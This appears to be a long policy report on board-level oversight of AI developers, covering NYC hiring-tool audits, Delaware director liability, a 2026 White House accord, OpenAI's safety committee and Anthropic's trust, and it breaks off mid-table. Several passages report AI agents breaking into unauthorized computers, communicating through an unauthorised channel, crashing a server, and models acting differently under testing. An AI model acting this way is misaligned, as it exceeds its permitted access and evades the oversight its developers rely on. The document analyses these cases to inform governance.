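The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group. This is the rate at which the tool selects members of that group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring. The city's law has no such threshold and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, does not require anyone to act on a disparity.

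For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool that it covers. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, and the city's rules cover one only if its score replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can say that its recruiters only consider the score, and an applicant has no way to check. The researchers called a missing audit "null compliance" because it could mean either that the employer had broken the law or that the law did not apply.

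Employers also have an incentive to withhold poor results, because publishing a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the law's maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation. Employers with good results don't face this risk, so the published audits are likely to make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations,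 according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Frontier AI laws avoid some of these problems. There are only a few large developers, and a threshold based on revenue or computing power leaves them less room to decide that a law does not apply. Regulators know whom to ask for an audit and will notice if one is missing. But the EU and Illinois could still repeat the mistake of requiring a test without specifying what must happen after a bad result. An agency that checks only whether a document exists could also miss as much as New York's did.

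### What banks did after stress tests

Bank stress tests are an example of testing in which a bad result has financial consequences. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has tested whether large banks would have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive a hypothetical recession. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital, which leaves less to pay out to shareholders.

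In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), the economists Kristle Cortés, Yuliya Demyanyk, Lei Li and colleagues found that the banks most affected by stress tests moved small-business lending away from risky areas and raised interest rates. But total credit did not fall, because smaller banks that were not tested took over some of the lending. Strict tests for the largest AI developers could similarly push risky customers towards smaller companies or models that anyone can download.

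The comparison with banks fails because AI risk is harder to measure. Bank supervisors can use decades of loan defaults to estimate losses in dollars, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a loan does not. Banks can hold extra capital against losses from almost any cause, but an AI developer has no general reserve that would stop a model from breaking into a hospital's network. Risk that moves to a small bank is limited by the bank's size, whereas a small developer's model can do as much damage as an equally capable model from a large developer.

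## What board-level oversight of AI ethics consists of

OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra because the people who controlled the launch acted on the test results. At another company, the same results might have stayed with the testers, or reached only executives who had promised customers a release date. Board oversight is meant to bring such results to directors, who answer for the whole company and can overrule its chief executive. But companies and politicians also use "board", "council" and "committee" for bodies with much less power.

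### Who can know, decide and stop

Suppose that two weeks before a launch, a developer's testers find that the new model sometimes breaks into computers it isn't authorized to access. The product team thinks the risk is small and wants to go ahead, but the testers disagree.

An advisory AI ethics board would probably not hear about the dispute. Its members are outsiders, such as professors and former officials, who meet a few times a year and see what managers choose to show them. They can recommend a delay but cannot order one, and if the company ignores them they can only protest or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven active members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*, 2023).

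A review committee of the company's own staff would know far more, because its members can read the test records and ask the testers what worries them. Microsoft has such a committee, which advises its leaders, and Schuett and colleagues credit one at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A staff committee may have the power to delay a launch, but its members work for the executives whose plans they review, and those executives can overrule or reassign them.

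A committee of the board of directors ranks above the executives. Directors are entitled to see the company's records, and the full board can dismiss the chief executive. But the committee has only the powers that the board delegates to it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, while another company's might only "review and discuss" safety. Directors also mostly work part-time and rely on papers that managers write, so a committee could be legally entitled to see test results but never learn that they exist.

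The last arrangement is an outside body that appoints directors. Anthropic has a trust designed to choose a majority of its board, and a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Such a body can replace directors who keep approving dangerous models, though this takes much longer than two weeks. It does not normally decide whether a particular model is launched.

| | Advisory ethics board | Staff review committee | Committee of directors | Body that appoints directors |
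|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Outsiders | Employees | Some of the company's directors | Trustees, or the directors of another organisation |
| What it can know | What managers show it | Test records, plans and colleagues' doubts | Any company record, if it knows what to ask for | Whatever its founding documents entitle it to |
| What it can decide | What to recommend | What executives delegate to it | What the full board delegates to it | Who sits on the board |
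| Whether it can stop a launch | No | Sometimes, until an executive overrules it | Yes, if it has that power or persuades the full board | Only indirectly, by changing the directors |

Some bodies do not fit the table. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, consists of outsiders, but its decisions bind the company. Those decisions concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, so the board could not delay one of Meta's AI models. A committee of directors can also be weaker than it looks if one person controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who obstruct him.

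### Five choices in designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues use "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. They break its design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They focus on whether each choice would help prevent harm to large numbers of people.

An ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Its advice to directors could cover much more than launches. For example, it might warn that a partnership with an army, or a new investor who cares only about profit, would lead the company away from its stated purpose. The ethics board would need direct contact with the directors, preferably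 with a risk committee, because it usually can't force them to do anything.

Giving an ethics board more to do could make a company less safe. If engineers expect the board to catch problems, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves, and a board with time only for a quick check will not make up for that. Schuett and colleagues think a general review of risk management by the board would add a lot at a company with no internal auditors, but little at one that has them. They find the whistleblowing role very promising but easy to get wrong. An engineer who has found a serious flaw could report it to the board without leaking dangerous details outside the company, but only if she trusts the board not to expose her.

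An ethics board's legal structure determines how easily the company can get rid of it. An internal ethics board is part of the company, so management or the directors can usually dissolve it. An external one is a separate legal entity, perhaps a non-profit, that works with the company under a contract. The contract can give the ethics board rights to information and require the company to follow its decisions, but it can also expire, and the company can refuse to renew it.

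Choosing members is difficult. Google closed an outside advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members. Reputation is also a poor guide to whether someone can do the work. Schuett and colleagues warn that reviewing risk management takes specific expertise that most ethics board members lack, and more time than part-time members have. Ten members who each gave four days a year would have eight person-weeks in total for all their work, compared with METR's 28 person-weeks for one question at Anthropic.

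The company must then decide whether the ethics board's decisions bind it. The strongest form is a binding veto over launches, but its effect depends on the voting rules. If a veto must be unanimous, one member friendly to management can prevent it. If one objection is enough to block a release, the company has a reason to appoint only people who never object. The rules should also cover what happens if the ethics board has not finished its review by the launch date, because a company that may treat silence as consent can avoid a veto by sending the papers late.

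An ethics board's resources include money, staff, and access to the model and the people who built it. A board that has to ask for its budget every year may hesitate to anger the company. Meta dealt with this by committing an initial $130 million in 2019 to a trust that pays for its Oversight Board. A well-funded board still needs access, because it cannot check whether the company's slides are accurate if it sees nothing else.

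United States law requires none of these choices for an ethics board. A company can give its ethics board every power on the list or none, and describe it in the same words either way.

### What Delaware law already expects of directors

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to make some effort to oversee the business. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, and called the shareholders' argument "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

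In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned Allen's reasoning into a test. A plaintiff must show one of two things:

- The directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and controlling the relevant risks.
- They set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring clear warnings.

Either way, the plaintiff must also show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no company can exempt its directors from liability for bad faith.

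Many claims fail on procedural grounds before a court hears any witnesses. The shareholder sues on behalf of the company, which would receive any damages, and the directors normally decide whether the company sues. To bypass them, she has to convince the judge that at least half the board could not consider the claim impartially, usually because those directors face a real prospect of being liable. She needs specific facts to show this before she can question directors or demand their emails in the lawsuit. She can ask to inspect company records first, but in March 2025 Delaware narrowed that right, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

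*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a danger central to the business. Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and almost nothing else. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed its factories and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder inspected the company's records and found that Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no regular time for directors to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board minutes did not show that directors ever heard of them.

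A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It regarded food safety as "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which sold only ice cream, and held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a board-level system for monitoring such a risk. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed government food rules and that inspectors had visited its factories. This defence failed because it concerned what managers did, not whether the directors had tried to oversee them. The case later settled for $60 million. In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and that case settled for $237.5 million.

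A company that sells little except AI models resembles Blue Bell, so a court could well regard the risk of a model causing serious harm as mission critical. That would be harder to argue about Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, although Boeing's size did not protect its directors. Even then, directors can probably satisfy their duty just by giving the subject to a committee, discussing it regularly, requiring managers to report problems and keeping minutes. If the committee hears about the model that breaks into computers, asks sensible questions and wrongly sides with the product team, *Marchand* does not make its members liable.

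Another limit is that courts have mostly applied *Caremark* where a company acted illegally, and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company, sued its directors after hackers used its software to get into its customers' systems. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed the claim. He accepted that the board's committees had reported poorly on cybersecurity but did not find bad faith, and he noted that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

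Until recently, few laws covered the safety of AI models, so a shareholder would have struggled to identify one that a developer had broken. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act help fill that gap. A developer that ignores its own safety framework may now be violating SB 53, and directors who knew of this and did nothing would be much more exposed to liability than SolarWinds's directors were. A statute can therefore increase directors' obligations under Delaware law even if it doesn't mention directors.

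Even a successful *Caremark* claim would do little for people harmed by an AI model. Only shareholders can bring one, and only after the company has suffered a loss. A hospital whose records a model had deleted would need other grounds to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The public cannot enforce that duty either, because only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over it. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's precedents do not bind its directors.

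### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes beyond Delaware law on paper, because it names the board committee that *Marchand* only encourages. Trump and six technology executives signed it after a meeting at the White House:

- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei
- Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai
- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that train AI models
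- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman
- Elon Musk for xAI, which, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes, is now part of SpaceX

Microsoft and Amazon also build large models but did not sign. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" on the day of the signing.

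Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording at length, and in substance the layers are:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
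2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees and receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

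Directors often hear about risk only from managers, a weakness this design addresses. Under the accord, the external auditor also reports to the committee. In the example of the model that breaks into computers, the directors would have two ways to learn of the problem even if the product team kept quiet.

The wording also leaves a lot out. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the developer decides what is intended, so a monitor designed to catch only the crudest break-ins could pass every audit. The committee has to make sure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not give it the power to hold a release until they are fixed. The accord also does not require a new committee. Listed American companies already have an audit committee of independent directors, and Google's parent company or Meta could give that committee the job.

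The accord also does not define who is qualified to act as an independent auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules on who may do it, but her objection is sound. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and their directors might not be able to tell how good theirs were.

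#### No penalties, and a few dates

The accord sets no penalty for a company that takes none of the four steps. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and leaves open whether Congress should later make them law. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", according to Duball. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had complied might break ordinary laws against deception, but one that openly abandoned the accord would not. NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so even full compliance might change less than the list suggests.

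Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early October he named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority, so it cannot compel companies to make the progress it asks for.

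The September text set no dates, but the task force met all six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

The commitment on the board committee is the weakest of all. According to the White House text reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January 2027 "to review its compliance with the Accord". A company whose committee had not met by then would not necessarily have broken the commitment. The committee's stated task has also narrowed since September, from overseeing the controls and getting faults fixed to checking compliance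 with a two-page document.

Another difficulty is that the directors may meet before there is any external report for them to read. Stan reports that a company can hire its auditor on 31 December and hold the committee's meeting a month later, and that no deadline applies to the audit itself. METR's assessment of one question at Anthropic took eleven weeks. An auditor that started on 1 January and worked at that pace would finish in the second half of March. The first meeting could still be useful if the directors settled what the auditor will examine and insisted on hearing from it without managers in the room.

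### Which countries require an ethics committee

No US federal, US state or EU law requires a company to have a board committee for AI. A developer could meet SB 53's duty to describe its internal governance by describing a system in which directors have no role. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep its safety committee, but those agreements bind no other company.

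American lawmakers have required board committees in other industries. Listed companies have needed an audit committee of independent directors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and large banks have needed a risk committee since the financial crisis. Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers but so far has not.

The EU comes closer through its Code of Practice. Companies that sign the safety chapter (Meta has not) must assign clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code presumes that they have done this properly if, among other things, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the risk. This gives signatories a good reason to set up a board committee but does not oblige them to, since they can choose another independent body or show that a different arrangement works as well.

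China makes some ethics committees compulsory. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023, took effect on 1 December that year. They require universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies to set up an ethics review committee if they work in life sciences, medicine or AI and their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members and include both men and women, someone from outside the organisation, and experts in the technology, ethics and law. The organisation has to register the committee with the government within 30 days and report on its work every year.

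Researchers must apply to the committee before they begin, and it can approve a project, demand changes or reject it. A decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. If all seven members attend, five can approve a project over the objections of the only outsider and one other member. Some projects need a second review by experts organised by the authorities. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. The second review is not required if another approval process already covers the ethical questions. In August 2025 the industry ministry published more detailed draft measures for AI alone, which would let organisations use outside service centres for ethics review.

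The Chinese committee can stop work much earlier than an American board committee would normally hear of it, because it rules on research as well as releases. But the measures do not require any directors to sit on it. The organisation appoints the members, most of whom can be its own employees, so the committee most resembles a staff review committee with a legal basis. Its independence depends heavily on how the organisation treats members who vote no.

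Article 28 of South Korea's AI Basic Act allows, but does not require, AI businesses, universities and research institutions to set up a private ethics committee to uphold the government's AI ethics principles. The committee can check whether the organisation follows those principles, investigate safety and human rights, supervise research and train staff. Its members cannot all be of the same sex, at least one must be able to judge social and ethical questions, and at least one must come from outside the organisation.

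| | Body | Compulsory? | Outsiders | Power over a project or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ethics review committee | Yes, for sensitive AI research | At least one | Can reject a project before it starts |
| South Korea | Private ethics committee | No | At least one, if the committee exists | Whatever the organisation gives it |
| EU | Board committee or other independent body, under the Code of Practice | No | Not specified | Oversight of systemic risk |
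| United States | Independent board committee, under the White House accord | No | Independent directors | Receives reports and ensures fixes, with no stated power to stop a release |

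## Whether oversight by boards changes what companies do

Board oversight is unlikely to change what a company does unless directors receive the facts about a model, understand them, and have both the power and the incentive to overrule managers. Even a well-informed director may keep quiet if a delay would greatly reduce the value of her shares.

The White House accord mostly addresses the first premise, by having auditors report to directors. Evidence on all three premises comes from a few AI companies and from industries where governments have long required board committees.

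### Two advisory boards

Google dissolved its outside council too early for it to test any of the premises. The company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to give non-binding advice on subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice.

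Axon's ethics board also had only advisory power, but it changed at least one product. In 2019, a year after Axon set it up, the board recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed. The decision held until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

In 2022 Axon's ethics board considered a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against it. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools, a use the board had not reviewed. Axon paused the project within days, as nine board members were resigning in protest. The resignations worked where the vote had not because they embarrassed the company in public. But the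 members who resigned could not apply that pressure again, and Axon had almost no ethics board left to consult about its next product.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had far more power in November 2023. It ran the non-profit that controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

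Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The accounts are compatible because directors who cannot rely on their chief executive have lost their main source of information, whether or not they object to a particular model.

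Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the reversal shows that it lacked the practical power to make the dismissal last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and their departure would have left OpenAI with hardly any staff. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A decision to delay one model would threaten employees much less, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could do that.

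### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024, shortly after the two leaders of its long-term safety team resigned. Altman was a member until September, when the committee became independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

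The restructuring of October 2025 turned this company policy into a promise to the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee several specific rights:

- It can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and receives the information that the board receives about safety.
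- It has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security, its members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. The best evidence that it has played an active role is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that requests for more information had delayed other models and that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

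A committee of directors therefore delayed model releases at a frontier developer, and few other measures in this field can be shown to have done the same. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether they were safer afterwards. The managers' lack of resistance could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

#### What the committee knew before the break-in

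The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in are a harder test of whether directors receive the facts. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

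Kolter's right to information might not have helped. He is entitled to what managers share with the company's board, but if staff decided in June that the problem was minor, managers may have had nothing to share. A committee would need its own source, such as an auditor or a technical team that reads incident logs, to learn about a danger that managers have misjudged.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any dedicated staff. Under the agreement with California, the company must provide the non-profit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the non-profit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore probably get a technical team by asking for one, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

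OpenAI's directors have mixed incentives. Nearly all sit on the boards of both the non-profit and the for-profit company, so the non-profit's directors mostly supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in the year after the restructuring run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

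Delaware required that, within a year, the non-profit have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). For most of that year Kolter was the only such director. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the non-profit's board and the committee. He attends meetings of the company's board but cannot vote.

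Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Given these views, OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it had wanted a purely symbolic committee. He also asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because the public does not know what the two formal delays achieved.

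Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, on the advice of a group of staff. An approved launch goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and intervenes.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to solve the problem of incentives. Anthropic says the trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company and that their main power is to choose directors. When the company set up the trust in 2023, the trust could fill one of the board's five seats, would later fill three, and could also receive advance notice of some important board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

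The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before going public on 19 November, states that the trust can elect and remove those four directors but has no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on those matters, which include the election of the other three directors.

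A four-to-three board majority is lost if one of the four seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had appointed three directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant. If those three had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

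Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to Anthropic's board.

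According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither has spent his career in AI. Both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry must test its products before selling them, but they would still depend on others to tell them whether a test result was alarming.

The trust has appointed directors, but no public record shows that it has removed one or that its directors have blocked a model. The trust may still influence the company, since a chief executive may act more cautiously knowing that a majority of the board answers to people with no shares, but outsiders could not check whether this happens.

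### Why companies with committees look safer

Comparing companies that have an ethics committee with companies that don't would be a misleading way to judge whether committees work, because careful companies are more likely to choose to set one up.

Suppose 50 careful companies average one serious accident each in a decade, and 50 careless ones average four. Forty of the careful companies and ten of the careless ones create a safety committee, and the committees have no effect on accidents. The companies with committees will still average 1.6 accidents and those without will average 3.4, so the committees will appear to have prevented more than half the accidents.

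The bias can also make committees look worse than they are. Some companies create one because they are in trouble, as OpenAI did when its safety leaders left. If enough companies did this, committees would seem to cause accidents.

A law that makes companies set up a committee helps researchers separate the committee's effect from the effect of companies' own choices. They can compare companies that the law forced to change with companies that already complied, and see whether the gap between them changed after the law took effect. If the law applies only above a certain size, they can also compare companies just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. Both methods remove most of the effect of companies' own choices, but they need dozens of companies, and far fewer than that build frontier models.

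### Committees that the law required

#### Audit committees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano reviewed earlier research and concluded that full independence would probably not reduce wrongdoing or improve performance. Most of that research had compared companies that chose their own arrangements.

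*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, compares companies that the law forced to replace insiders on their audit committees with companies that already met the rule, between 2000 and 2005. On average, adding outside directors made little difference to financial performance. But performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and got worse at companies they found hard to understand. The researchers judged how easy a company was to understand partly by how many financial analysts covered it and how well they forecast its profits.

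This is discouraging for AI because a frontier laboratory is among the hardest businesses for a part-time director to understand. But the study measured profits and share prices, and a director who delays a dangerous model may reduce both even though the public would want the delay.

The stock exchanges also began to require a majority of independent directors on most boards. Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein found in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure* (2009) that chief executives' pay fell by 17% more at companies that had to change than at those that already complied. This looked like good evidence that independent directors stand up to chief executives. But three years later, in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan found that two of the 865 companies accounted for 74% of the difference. Without those two, the difference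 would have been about 4%. One unusual company could distort a pattern among five or six AI developers even more easily, so such a pattern would be weak evidence.

Who chooses the directors also seems to matter. In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (2011), Joseph Carcello, Terry Neal, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and colleagues studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Independent and financially expert audit committees were associated with fewer corrections, but this association disappeared when the chief executive was involved in selecting directors. No law determined which companies fell into each group, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

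Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is Dario Amodei's sister and sits on the board committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects that committee to be independent, but KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for an exemption because the trust controls its board. The trust can elect its four directors without the founders' votes, so her seat on the committee is a less serious concern than it would be at a company without such a trust.

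#### Risk committees at banks

The closest precedent for an AI safety committee is a bank's risk committee, which watches for rare and very large losses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have one, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and colleagues tested both requirements in *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2024). They compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements, and banks above the size thresholds with banks below them. Neither the committee nor the risk officer detectably affected how risky the banks were. Regulators were tightening many other rules at the time, which could have hidden a modest benefit, but the study does not support the idea that requiring a committee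 is enough to reduce risk.

Earlier research was more encouraging about risk functions with real standing. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about 70 large American bank groups on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how often the risk committee met. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive had better returns in the crisis.

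Both studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements, so the results may reflect a caution that leads a bank both to pay its risk officer well and to avoid bad loans. The two kinds of evidence can still be reconciled, because Dodd-Frank could not easily make managers listen to the committees it required, and the earlier studies may have been measuring whether managers listened.

#### Social responsibility committees

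Committees on social responsibility or the environment are closest in purpose to an AI ethics committee, because they are meant to protect people other than shareholders. In *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (2013), Michelle Rodrigue, Michel Magnan and Charles Cho examined whether American companies in polluting industries behaved better if they had environmental committees and similar arrangements. They concluded that these were mostly symbolic and had little effect on environmental performance.

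Since 2014, India has gone further than most countries by requiring companies above certain thresholds for size or profit to form a social responsibility committee of directors. These companies must also spend 2% of their average profits on social causes or explain why they have not. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018), by Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna, found that companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, while large companies that had been spending more reduced it.

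The law therefore changed what companies did, though not always in the direction its supporters wanted. It introduced the committee and the spending target together, but spending moved towards 2% from both above and below, which suggests that the target caused most of the change. A national AI rule that set a numerical minimum, such as one for safety spending, could likewise give the most careful developers an excuse to do less.

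### How many boards oversee AI, and what directors know

Most large companies use AI that others have built, so their boards face different questions from those at OpenAI or Anthropic. Their disclosures still show how quickly directors have taken up the subject. The accounting firm EY, in *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), reviewed what companies in the Fortune 100, a list of America's largest by revenue, had told their shareholders:

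| What the company disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
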